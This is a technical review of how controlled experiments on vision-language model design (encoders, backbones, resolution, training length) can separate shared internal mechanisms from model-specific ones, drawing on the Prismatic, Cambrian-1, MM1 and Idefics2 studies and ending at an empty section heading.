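# Using controlled vision-language model comparisons to tell shared mechanisms from model-specific ones

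## How vision-language models are built and what it means for a mechanism to be shared

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts and documents, and control robots. Most open VLMs join an existing image network to an existing language model. A builder therefore has to choose which image network and language model to use, how to connect them, how large the input images should be, which parts to train, and in what order. In 2024, four studies (Prismatic VLMs, Cambrian-1, MM1 and Idefics2) varied these choices more or less one at a time.

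Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations behind a network's output, have been examining individual VLMs to find out how information from an image reaches the answer. A process found in one VLM might be common to VLMs generally, result from a particular design choice, or be an accident of that one trained model. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing models, and most of the available comparisons have problems.

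### From an image and a question to an answer

Suppose an image shows three black dots and the prompt asks how many there are. In the notation that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) use in *Prismatic VLMs*, slightly simplified, the answer is

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LM}\big([\,F(V(\text{image}));\ \mathrm{embed}(\text{prompt})\,]\big)$$

V is the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 that interpretability researchers often study, V takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches with one vector each. F is the connector, a small trained module that maps each vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings. Each mapped vector is called a visual token and represents part of the image. The square brackets mean that the visual tokens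 and the embedded words of the prompt are joined into a single sequence. LM, the language backbone, is a pretrained language model. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers, in which attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and at the last position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. If the model answers correctly, "3" has the highest probability.

The formula doesn't specify where the counting happens. V might already encode the number, or LM might add up dots from separate visual tokens.

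Builders train the model on triples of image, prompt and answer, minimising −log p(answer | image, prompt). *Pretraining* is the long early phase on broad data. The term covers the separate earlier training of V and LM and, in bigger projects, a joint phase on images and text. *Instruction tuning* is a later, shorter phase on requests paired with good responses. *Freezing* a part means leaving its weights unchanged while other parts train. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which involves all three. The connector first trains alone on 558,000 captioned images, with V and LM frozen. Then the connector and LM train together on 665,000 instruction examples, with V still frozen.

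### What the encoder learned beforehand

A frozen encoder keeps what it learned in its own training, so the training objective matters. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, is a *contrastive* encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training it on batches of N images with their texts. Each step computes a vector for every image and every text, then adjusts the networks to make the N true pairs more similar and the N² − N false pairings less similar. A batch of 32,768 has over a billion false pairings. The training set had 400 million image-text pairs. SigLIP, a later encoder, also learns by contrasting images with texts.

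DINOv2 is *self-supervised*, which means here that it learns from images without any text. According to *DINOv2* (2023), training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, where the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two get different crops of the same image, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. Some patches are also masked in the student's input, and at those positions the student is trained to match the output of the teacher, which gets the patches unmasked. One would expect CLIP features to favour what captions mention, and DINOv2 features to keep more of the layout and local detail that captions leave out.

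That expectation is hard to test because the encoders differ in training data as well as objective. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million curated images, and CLIP on a different, larger collection from the internet. Karamcheti and colleagues found that CLIP and SigLIP made better VLMs than DINOv2 did, but they point out that the advantage could come from the contrastive objective or from the internet collections, which contain sketches, diagrams and animated graphics that DINOv2's data lack.

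### What the interpretability methods can establish

*Probing* trains a small classifier to read some property, such as the number of dots, from a model's internal activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* stresses. The classifier may also be computing the property itself. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, guard against this second problem by training a control probe on shuffled labels and counting only the real probe's margin over it. On questions about simple rendered scenes, probes on a Qwen model beat their controls by a wide margin, while probes on LLaVA-1.5 beat theirs only slightly. The control has limits, because a probe can also succeed when the property is easy to read from the image. Che, Xue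 and colleagues (2026) note in *Counting Circuits* that on very simple synthetic images, a linear probe can reach over 99% accuracy at counting before the VLM has processed the input at all, so its success shows nothing about the model.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its answer. The experimenter runs the model on two nearly identical images, say three dots and five dots, copies some activations from the five-dot run into the three-dot run, and checks whether the answer changes to five. Che and colleagues did this with 100 image pairs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. Before layer 15, replacing the visual tokens changed the answer. From layer 15 on, their influence fell steeply and the last token of the prompt became the main influence. This is causal evidence that the patched activations carry the count at that depth, but only for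 the kind of image pair tested. It doesn't show what computation produced those activations.

*Attention knockout* blocks chosen tokens from attending to others. If the model then fails to answer correctly, it needed the blocked route on those inputs. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because transformers contain backup components that may take over when the usual route is blocked.

The *logit lens* applies the model's final output matrix to the activations at a middle layer to show which words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. In Qwen2.5-VL, the correct number starts to appear among the top ten candidates between layers 19 and 26 and reaches first place in the last two layers. The method assumes that middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. When they don't, the lens gives noise even though the information is present, so a weaker reading in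 model A than in model B may reflect a mismatch in model A's coordinates rather than missing information.

*Sparse autoencoders* are auxiliary networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. They are good for proposing candidate features, but researchers still have to intervene on a feature to show that the model relies on it, and match features across two models' dictionaries to show that the models share it.

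### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who writes that two VLMs "process images in the same way" could mean any of the following:

- They give the same answers. Benchmarks test this.
- They hold the same information internally, which is what probes and lenses address.
- They compute the answer by the same steps. This needs interventions, and the interventions have to have matching effects in both models.
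- They do so at the same depth.

None of the first three guarantees the next. Tiny networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial, are a clear example. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes two circuits that earlier researchers had found for this task. Both place the numbers a and b as points on a circle. The "clock" circuit adds the two angles. The "pizza" circuit takes the midpoint between the two points, and later layers recover the answer from that. The two circuits have the same information at the input and give the same answers, but they compute those answers in different steps.

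McCracken and colleagues then argue that the difference between the circuits disappears at a higher level of description. In both circuits, they say, groups of neurons each narrow the answer to a set of near-equivalent candidates, and the output is the number on which the groups agree. This seems right to me, but a claim that two circuits use "the same steps" is incomplete until it specifies whether the steps are those of the abstract algorithm or the mechanical detail.

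Layer numbers are hard to compare across models with different numbers of layers. Layer 14 is halfway through a 28-layer backbone but less than halfway through LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. Converting to percentages only partly solves this, because two models may well perform the same step at different relative depths. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), which compares three generations of Qwen models, warns against assuming that a fixed fraction of depth always serves the same function, since one of the three has 24 layers instead of 28 and only six of those 24 use full attention.

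### Shared, design-dependent and checkpoint-specific

A *shared mechanism* is an internal process that performs the same causal role in every tested design. A *design-dependent mechanism* appears or changes predictably with one design choice. A *checkpoint-specific mechanism* differs even between checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) of the same design, for instance because training started from different random weights. A study with only one trained model per design cannot tell the last two kinds apart. If model A has a process that model B lacks, a second model trained with A's recipe might lack it too.

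Calling a mechanism "universal" claims more than calling it "shared", because the claim covers every design in a stated class, including untested ones. The idea in its current form goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers whose third "speculative claim" was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in activation space that responds to some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them. The evidence was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in four different classifiers. Olah and colleagues called this anecdotal. They said proper evidence would require characterising the features well enough to rule out merely correlated ones (a fur detector and a dog detector fire on many of the same pictures),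 then showing that the same weight structure connects them in each model. They also allowed that some lessons might transfer between models while others would have to be learned afresh for each one.

Later evidence is fairly consistent with models sharing some features and circuits but not all. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1 to 5% of neurons recur across GPT-2 language models trained from different random weights. This figure may understate how much the models share, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and studies with sparse autoencoders find much more similarity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that the evidence supports a weak form of universality but not the strong form, in which the same core features and circuits arise in all models with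 similar training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) takes a stronger position, calling universality a fundamental premise of the field and arguing that without it, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. That argument gives a reason to hope for universality but no evidence about whether any given VLM mechanism is universal.

### Why two downloaded models are not enough

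The easy way to look for design-dependent mechanisms is to download two well-known VLMs and compare them. Take LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, a much stronger model that the Qwen team described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Both fit the formula with V, F and LM. Here is what differs:

| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Qwen3-VL (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP, frozen | SigLIP-2, trained further |
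| Image size | fixed, 336 × 336 | follows the image |
| Visual tokens | 576 | vary with image size |
| Connector | two-layer network, one patch per token | two-layer network, four patches per token |
| Entry of image features | backbone input | backbone input and first three layers |
| Position information | place in the sequence | time, height and width |
| Language backbone | Vicuna v1.5 | Qwen3 |
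| Multimodal training data | about 1.2 million examples | about 2.2 trillion tokens, plus post-training |
| Training phases | two | four of pretraining, three of post-training |
| Visual material in training | still images | still images, video, long documents |

The extra entry points in the fifth row come from DeepStack, a technique that adds features from intermediate encoder layers to the early layers of the backbone. Any internal difference between the two models could come from DeepStack, any other row, or several rows together.

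Che and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on other models and found the same handover from visual tokens to the last prompt token in Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, but not in LLaVA-1.5. In one appendix, they suggest that the circuit in LLaVA-1.5 stayed underdeveloped during training. In another, they interpret the same figure as evidence that Qwen2.5-VL's architecture allows more efficient counting circuits. Either explanation could be true, and the comparison can't distinguish between them.

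LLaVA-1.5 at first counted black dots correctly in 24% of images, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL. After fine-tuning on simple synthetic images, it reached 75% with its architecture unchanged. Its architecture therefore does not prevent it from counting dots, and training looks like a better explanation for that gap than architecture. On CountBenchQA, a test with real-world objects, the same fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5 only from 42% to 48%, while Qwen2.5-VL started at 80%. The cause of that second gap remains open.

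### Ablations, confounds and interactions

Researchers can avoid this problem by training the models themselves and varying one *design axis*, a choice that can change while the others stay fixed. An experiment that removes or swaps a single component is an *ablation*. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for silencing an activation inside a trained model.) The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of its model trained with and without DeepStack. DeepStack sped up training but did not meaningfully improve benchmark results. Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with Qwen3-VL could not have isolated this effect, because those models differ in many other ways.

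A *confound* is another difference between two models that could explain a result credited to the difference being studied. Even careful ablations can contain confounds. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 through a series of small changes and reported scores after each. One step, "scale up resolution", increased the input from 224 to 336 pixels and raised the score on GQA, a visual question-answering benchmark, from 50.3 to 51.4. This step also replaced the CLIP encoder with a version trained for an additional epoch at the higher resolution, and increased the number of visual tokens from 256 to 576. The gain might come from finer detail, the different encoder weights, or the additional computation that the extra tokens allow in the backbone.

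An *interaction* is a case in which the effect of one design choice depends on the setting of another. Write y(a, b) for a model's score with choice A off or on (a = 0 or 1) and choice B off or on. The interaction is

$$[\,y(1,1) - y(1,0)\,] - [\,y(0,1) - y(0,0)\,]$$

that is, the effect of B with A on, minus the effect of B with A off. If it is zero, the two effects simply add up. Estimating it takes all four models, and a ladder supplies only three of them. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaVA's linear connector with a two-layer one, the score on the perception benchmark MME rose from 1323.8 to 1355.2, but by then they had already added new training data and a new prompt format. Whether the connector would have helped as much without those additions, the ladder cannot show. Idefics2 supplies a case, with numbers, in which the better of two designs depends on which parts of the model the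 builders train.

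## Prismatic VLMs and one change at a time from a common baseline

Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 cumulatively, keeping each improvement before trying the next. Karamcheti and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 in their own code and tested each change separately against that baseline, so every change has the same point of comparison.

### The baseline and its controls

The baseline has the same components, training data and two training stages as LLaVA-1.5, and comes in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. It adds blank borders to non-square images to make them square (letterbox padding).

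Karamcheti and colleagues also fixed the random initialization of the connector and the order of the training examples. Connectors can't always start from the same weights, though, because an encoder with wider feature vectors needs a connector of a different shape.

Prismatic VLMs describes its reproduction of LLaVA-1.5 as successful, and the 7B model came very close to the official one on general questions about photographs, scoring 76.8 on VQAv2 against 76.5. The scores differed more on localization, where the model must output the coordinates of a box around the object a phrase describes. The 7B reproduction scored 60.5 on RefCOCO against the official model's 55.1, and 41.8 against 35.1 on OCID-Ref, which uses cluttered scenes. At 13B, the reproduction scored lower on RefCOCO, 64.8 against 66.8. So training the same recipe in different code can move a localization score by five points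 or more, and a five-point gap between models from two different groups is weak evidence about design. Comparisons within the Prismatic set should be steadier because the models share one codebase.

### Twelve benchmarks and one p-value

The evaluation suite has three groups of four benchmarks:

- Open questions: VQAv2, GQA, TextVQA (reading text in images) and VizWiz (which includes questions that the image can't answer).
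- Localization: RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg and OCID-Ref.
- "Challenge" sets with fixed answer options: VSR (true-or-false statements about spatial relations), TallyQA (counting), POPE (whether a named object is present, a test of hallucination) and AI2D (science diagrams).

These benchmarks have different scales, so Karamcheti and colleagues convert each score into a z-score. For model m on benchmark b with score s,

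$$z_{m,b} = \frac{s_{m,b} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on that benchmark. A model's global score is the average of its twelve z-scores. POPE scores run from about 82 to 88 and RefCOCO scores from about 19 to 79, so one point on POPE counts for much more than one point on RefCOCO. The pool of models matters too, since adding one very poor model raises σ and shrinks every other difference on that benchmark.

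Prismatic VLMs judges a design choice by pairing models that have the default setting with models that have the alternative, then running a one-sided t-test on the normalized differences. It counts a result as significant if p is below 0.01. A t-test needs several differences to estimate their spread, and some of these comparisons have only one trained model on each side, so the spread presumably comes from variation across benchmarks. If so, a small p-value means that one particular model beat another fairly consistently across benchmarks, but not necessarily that a newly trained pair would differ in the same way. The twelve benchmarks also aren't all independent, since three of them are variants of RefCOCO.

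VSR contributes even less than its share. Fifteen of the 7B models, all using Vicuna 7B, scored exactly 51.47% on it, the score a model gets by always giving the more common answer. With that backbone, a change of encoder or image processing had almost no chance of affecting the VSR score, even if it changed the model's spatial understanding.

### Resizing, backbones and training time

Here are some of the scores for the 7B models. The first row is the baseline, and each later row changes one thing from it. The p-values for some comparisons also draw on other models.

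| Model | p | TextVQA | VizWiz | RefCOCO | VSR | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Vicuna, letterbox, one epoch) | | 44.5 | 54.3 | 64.1 | 51.5 | 54.9 |
| Stretch images to square | 0.018 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama-2 backbone | 0.349 | 44.9 | 56.0 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 55.3 |
| Mistral backbone | 0.031 (against Llama-2) | 44.4 | 55.3 | 71.1 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| No language-only data | 0.137 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 63.9 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
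| Two epochs | 0.005 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 71.2 | 53.9 | 54.9 |

Stretching or squeezing each image into a square did at least as well overall as padding it. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that padding wastes input, since more than 40% of a padded 16:9 image is blank. The improvement over padding had p = 0.0176, which they do not count as significant. They are less strict about adding two further instruction datasets, which gave p = 0.0146. That also misses their threshold, but their summary lists added data among the changes that "significantly boost performance". Cropping was clearly worse for localization, lowering RefCOCO scores by about ten points.

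The first backbone comparison is between Llama-2, a *base* model trained only to predict text, and Vicuna v1.5, a version of Llama-2 tuned to follow instructions. The test found no reliable advantage (p = 0.349), which doesn't show that the two are equal. On VSR, Llama-2 was 12 points ahead at 7B and 4 points behind at 13B. Karamcheti and colleagues also report that the Vicuna models wrote longer answers and invented more, in one example saying that a man was holding a knife when he wasn't. The extra invention did not show up in the POPE scores, which were 86.6 for Vicuna and 86.7 for Llama-2. The system prompt is a confound, because the Vicuna models get one that asks for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and the Llama-2 models get none. Some of the extra length may therefore come from the prompt.

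Mistral 7B beats Llama-2 on language-only benchmarks, but the VLMs built on it were not significantly better overall (p = 0.031). Results on individual benchmarks differed more, with Mistral gaining about six points over Llama-2 on RefCOCO and losing about five on AI2D. In *LLaVA-MORE*, Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025) later tried newer backbones with the same CLIP encoder and LLaVA's two training stages. With Llama-3.1-8B, AI2D rose from LLaVA-1.5's 56.4 to 61.8 and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 69.0 to 76.3. GQA rose by only 1.2 points and POPE fell by half a point. So a stronger backbone can help a lot on some kinds of question, and the 2024 result doesn't show that the backbone hardly matters. Backbone strength is also not a single design axis, since AI2D rose with Llama-3.1 and fell with Mistral.

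The result for training time is the most convincing of these. A second epoch, or pass through the data, raised all twelve scores. The RefCOCO score rose with each increase in training time, from 64.1 at one epoch to 67.0 at 1.25, 68.6 at 1.5, 71.2 at two and 71.8 at three. The VizWiz scores for the same five models were 54.3, 57.3, 56.4, 55.2 and 56.2, which looks more like noise.

This complicates the other comparisons, because nearly all of them stop after one epoch, when the baseline is still learning to localize. Mistral's RefCOCO score after one epoch is almost the same as Vicuna's after two. Mistral may support better localization, or it may just learn the box format faster. The difference matters to someone looking for a design-dependent mechanism, and comparing the two backbones at two or three epochs would help to show which explanation is right.

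### Removing the language-only data

About 40,000 of the 665,000 instruction examples contain no image. They are ChatGPT conversations that users shared online, and in many of them the user asks for something offensive or unsafe and ChatGPT declines. When Karamcheti and colleagues trained Vicuna and Llama-2 models without these examples, overall performance rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.137).

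They then gave the models openly toxic prompts, mostly about race, nationality and gender. A Llama-2 model trained without the conversations produced plainly racist text about an image, while the version trained with them had at least minimal safeguards. The effect was strongest for base backbones, which makes sense because Vicuna had already learned from ChatGPT conversations before it became part of a VLM. Karamcheti and colleagues call this probing cursory. They give examples but no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

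Among the individual benchmarks, only VizWiz changed much, falling from 54.3 to 44.8 with Vicuna and from 56.0 to 43.6 with Llama-2. A drop this large in both pairs is unlikely to be chance, and small gains on other benchmarks offset it in the average. One guess is that conversations in which ChatGPT declines to answer also train a VLM to respond that a question is unanswerable. Scoring VizWiz's answerable and unanswerable questions separately would test this.

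Two VLMs can therefore have nearly the same average score but behave very differently on inputs outside the benchmarks. They must also differ internally, since they respond differently to the same toxic prompt. The Prismatic experiments measured only outputs, so equal scores there are no evidence of a shared mechanism.

### What a single baseline can establish

Studying six two-way choices one at a time takes seven models, the baseline and one for each change, while training every combination takes 2⁶ = 64. The seven-model design measures the effect of each change with everything else at the baseline setting. It assumes that the effects add up, which it cannot test.

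The Prismatic tables contain a few sets of four models that cover every combination of two choices. In one set, stretching images instead of padding them raised RefCOCO by 1.2 points with CLIP and lowered it by 1.7 with SigLIP, an interaction of −2.9. The SigLIP models also take larger images (384 pixels against 336), so the encoder isn't the only difference. In another set, swapping Vicuna for Llama-2 raised RefCOCO by 1.2 points at the baseline but lowered it by 0.2 in a model with the recommended stretched images and fused DINOv2 and SigLIP encoder, an interaction of −1.4.

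Karamcheti and colleagues report one training run per setting, so it is hard to tell whether either figure reflects more than random variation between runs. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, and the error in an interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of 2s. Fixing the initialization and batch order makes a run easier to repeat, but gives no estimate of s.

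Other work gives a rough idea of the size of run-to-run noise. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), a controlled study of an older family of image-text models, repeated fine-tuning ten times per model. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, but a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. Changing the random seed in pretraining also moved several tasks by over a point. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026), which trained modified LLaVA-1.5 models on the same 665,000 examples, treats a gain of 0.18 points averaged over six benchmarks as well within noise. By these standards, the second epoch's seven-point effect on RefCOCO is too large to attribute to noise, but an interaction of −1.4 could be noise.

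The baseline also changed during the study. The first experiment suggested that the connector doesn't need its own training stage, so Karamcheti and colleagues dropped that stage from all later runs. The experiments on resizing, backbones, data and epochs therefore vary a one-stage model that wasn't trained on the 558,000 captions. This might particularly affect the results on training time, because a connector that starts from random weights has more to learn in the first epoch. Part of the second epoch's benefit could come from making up for the missing stage.

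Karamcheti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test connectors that reduce the number of visual tokens, such as those in Flamingo and IDEFICS, and that they don't know how far their findings hold for larger models, for example those with 70 billion parameters or more. Their benchmarks also leave out long conversations about an image.

### The released models and their later use

Karamcheti and colleagues released all 49 VLMs, along with the training code and instructions for reproducing every result down to the batch order. According to Toyota Research Institute's model card, *PRISM Models*, the models were trained in January 2024 and released to help understand which design choices matter. The release includes the models with known racist outputs. It is useful for interpretability because it includes pairs of models that differ only in whether 40,000 text conversations were in the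 training data. A researcher could look inside these pairs for whatever produces the refusals.

Researchers still use the code for controlled comparisons. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) kept the one-stage recipe, Vicuna 7B, the seed and the batch order fixed, and swapped in several types of encoder. Three sizes of the VMamba encoder, all tuned for object detection, scored 29, 70 and 28 on RefCOCO, from smallest to largest. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla call the low scores "localization collapse", link them to particular combinations of encoder and input settings, and propose changes that stabilise training. An experimenter who picked the middle size as a baseline would have drawn the opposite conclusion about VMamba from one who picked either of the others.

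*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the best-known descendant of the checkpoints, a robot controller made by fine-tuning a 7B Prismatic model on 970,000 robot episodes so that it outputs movements instead of words. Several of the Prismatic findings did not carry over. Raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels made no difference to the robot's performance, although it had helped on the VLM benchmarks. Training continued to improve performance far beyond two epochs, and the final run used 27. Unfreezing the vision encoder, which had hurt the Prismatic models, was crucial. Because the task, the data and the training length all changed at once, these reversals don't identify a cause, but they do show that an effect measured around one baseline may not hold around another.

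Prismatic models are still used as starting points in robotics, for example in *MVP-LAM* (2026), and interpretability researchers have examined OpenVLA. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions in OpenVLA's activations that correspond to ideas such as speed, and changed its behaviour in simulation by intervening on them. They also steered π0, a robot model that does not descend from Prismatic, but they did so on a physical arm, so the two tests differ in more than the model. OpenVLA's Prismatic parent is a closer comparison because it has the same architecture and no robot training. If it already has the same directions, the robot data did not create them.

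## Cambrian-1 and the choice of vision encoder

In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) built VLMs around 23 different vision encoders, many more than any of the other three studies from that year. They judged each encoder by how well a language model could answer questions using its features, whereas researchers usually test how well a simple classifier can sort images using those features.

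### The experiment and its benchmarks

Each VLM uses Vicuna-1.5-7B as its language backbone and a small multilayer network as its connector. Training has the same two stages as LLaVA-1.5. The first trains only the connector, on 1.2 million examples, and the second uses 737,000 instruction examples. In the main comparison, the encoder stays frozen throughout.

Nine of the encoders are *language-supervised*, meaning they learned from images paired with text, as CLIP and SigLIP did. Seven are self-supervised, including DINOv2 at two image sizes. The other seven learned to outline objects, estimate depth, generate images or name the main object in a photograph.

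Tong and colleagues scored the VLMs on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions, knowledge, charts and text reading, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging positions. They based the groups mainly on which scores rose and fell together across the 23 VLMs. When they ran the benchmarks without the images, the knowledge scores hardly dropped, so those benchmarks give little information about an encoder.

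The existing vision-centric benchmarks were small (one of them, MMVP, has about 300 questions), so they built a larger one. CV-Bench has 2,638 multiple-choice questions, made from image datasets that already had labelled objects. It covers four tasks:

- Spatial relationship (650 questions): where one object is relative to another.
- Counting (788): how many objects of a kind there are, with wrong options close to the right one.
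- Depth order (600): which of two objects is closer to the camera.
- Relative distance (600): which of two objects is closer to a third.

Coloured boxes mark the objects where a question might otherwise be ambiguous. In the depth questions, an object counts as closer only if its farthest corner is nearer to the camera, by a set margin, than the other object's nearest corner. People then checked every question and corrected or removed the bad ones.

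The 3D half of CV-Bench tests depth order and relative distance with two-choice questions, so guessing scores about 50%. Many of the VLMs did little better, and the five in the table below scored between 51.6 and 56.6. With 1,200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most of the differences between encoders on this half are too small to interpret.

### The ranking

All nine language-supervised encoders finished above all the others on the overall average. A SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters and 384-pixel images came first, with 53.1. Here are five of the other results with frozen encoders, where each group score is the mean of four benchmarks:

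| Encoder | Learned from | Pixels | Visual tokens | Overall | Charts and text | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-XXL | images with text | 1024 | 576 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 49.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | images with text | 336 | 576 | 50.5 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| DFN-CLIP ViT-L | images with text | 224 | 256 | 46.0 | 29.6 | 45.8 |
| I-JEPA ViT-H | images only | 224 | 256 | 40.3 | 18.6 | 42.5 |
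| Supervised ViT-L | class labels | 224 | 196 | 39.1 | 18.9 | 38.9 |

ViT stands for vision transformer, a network in which every image patch can attend to every other patch. L and H are model sizes, and H is the larger. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it.

DFN-CLIP and I-JEPA are fairly closely matched, with the same image size and number of visual tokens. DFN-CLIP leads by 11 points on charts and text but by about 3 on vision-centric tasks. CLIP and DINOv2, both ViT-L networks with 576 tokens at 336 pixels, show a similar pattern. In a version of the experiment that also trained the encoders, CLIP scored 45.5 on charts and text, and DINOv2 scored 18.7. On vision-centric tasks, CLIP scored 50.2 and DINOv2 scored 47.5.

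I-JEPA, the supervised ViT and DINOv2 were trained very differently, yet their charts-and-text scores are within 0.3 points of each other. These scores seem to be the floor a VLM reaches when it can read almost nothing in the image.

Compared with the nine language-supervised encoders, DINOv2 at 518 pixels ranked fifth of ten on vision-centric tasks, ahead of OpenAI's CLIP. It ranked last in the other three groups. CLIP received only 336-pixel images, so higher resolution may partly explain DINOv2's good result on vision-centric tasks.

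### What changes along with the encoder

Replacing one downloaded encoder with another changes several things at once:

- The training objective.
- The number of training images, which is between 400 million and 10 billion for the language-supervised encoders, against DINOv2's 142 million.
- The content of those images. Tong and colleagues suggest that CLIP-style encoders do well on charts because their web images contain a lot of text.
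- The architecture and number of parameters.
- The resolution, which ranges from 224 to 1024 pixels in their experiment.
- The patch grid, and with it the number of visual tokens, which ranges from 196 to 1,024.

Only one of the nine language-supervised encoders took 224-pixel images, compared with seven of the other 14, so the average gap between the groups partly reflects image size. Resolution can't explain all of the results, though, because the segmentation encoder SAM took 1024-pixel images and came last.

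One pair of encoders in the set comes close to isolating the effect of resolution. Both are ConvNeXt-L models, one taking 512-pixel images and the other 1024-pixel images, and Tong and colleagues reduced the output of each to 576 tokens. The 1024-pixel encoder ranked third on charts and text, compared with seventh for the 512-pixel encoder, but only eighth compared with ninth on vision-centric tasks.

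Karamcheti and colleagues removed the resolution difference by giving four encoders the same 224-pixel images:

| Encoder | TextVQA | RefCOCO | GQA | TallyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.6 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 59.1 |
| SigLIP | 40.5 | 57.9 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| DINOv2 | 12.6 | 28.7 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| ImageNet ViT | 12.3 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 |

The two contrastive encoders were better overall than the other two (p = 7.11 × 10⁻⁸). This is strong evidence about these four encoders, but there are only two of each kind, and their training images still differ. Less importantly, the SigLIP model has about 400 million parameters, compared with 307 million for a ViT-L, and the ImageNet ViT uses 16-pixel patches while the others use 14-pixel ones.

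DINOv2 did worst of the four encoders at drawing boxes around objects (RefCOCO), which is surprising because one would expect it to preserve layout. It ranked fifth on vision-centric tasks in Cambrian-1, but there it had 518-pixel images, a separate training stage for the connector, and multiple-choice questions instead of having to write out coordinates. Any of these differences could explain the apparent conflict.

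McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *MM1*, varied some of the confounded properties separately. They trained CLIP-style encoders on one collection of data in two sizes and at two resolutions, and attached each to a language model with 2.9 billion parameters. These are the average scores when the prompt includes four worked examples:

| | 224 pixels | 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 58.7 | 62.4 |
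| ViT-H | 60.0 | 62.6 |

Higher resolution added 3.7 points with the smaller encoder and 2.6 with the larger one. Across their tests, McKinzie and colleagues report a gain of about 3% from higher resolution and usually under 1% from the larger encoder. Scores are available for all four combinations, so the interaction can be calculated as (62.6 − 62.4) − (60.0 − 58.7) = −1.1. Encoder size seems to matter less at the higher resolution, although a difference this small could be noise between training runs.

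Adding 300 million images with synthetic captions to the training data of the 224-pixel ViT-H raised its four-example score from 57.0 to 60.0, about as much as the higher resolution did. CLIP encoders tended to beat AIM, an encoder trained to reconstruct images without text, but McKinzie and colleagues call this comparison of training objectives inconclusive because AIM had seen less than half as much data.

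*What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024), the Idefics2 study, compared three encoders. At 224 pixels, CLIP-ViT-H scored 57.4 and EVA-CLIP-5B scored 60.2. SigLIP scored 60.7 at 384 pixels. The study attributes SigLIP's 3.3-point gain over CLIP to a better encoder, but SigLIP also used a higher resolution.

Later results suggest that resolution alone could produce a difference that large. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, tested the same type of SigLIP encoder at both sizes, and its average score rose from 55.4 at 224 pixels to 60.0 at 384. Their benchmarks and language backbone differ from those in the Idefics2 study, so one can't simply subtract 4.6 from SigLIP's score there. Still, the Idefics2 comparison doesn't rule out that SigLIP at 224 pixels would have done no better than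 CLIP. Finding out would require testing either CLIP at 384 pixels or SigLIP at 224 in the same pipeline.

The same problem affects two other conclusions in the study. Laurençon and colleagues suspect that EVA-CLIP-5B is badly undertrained because it only matched SigLIP despite having ten times as many parameters, but it also received much smaller images. They also conclude that the language backbone matters more than the encoder, because replacing Llama-1 with Mistral raised the score by 5.1 points (from 62.5 to 67.6). This compares one backbone upgrade with one encoder upgrade, and the encoder upgrade changed more than the encoder.

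### Encoders trained on the same images

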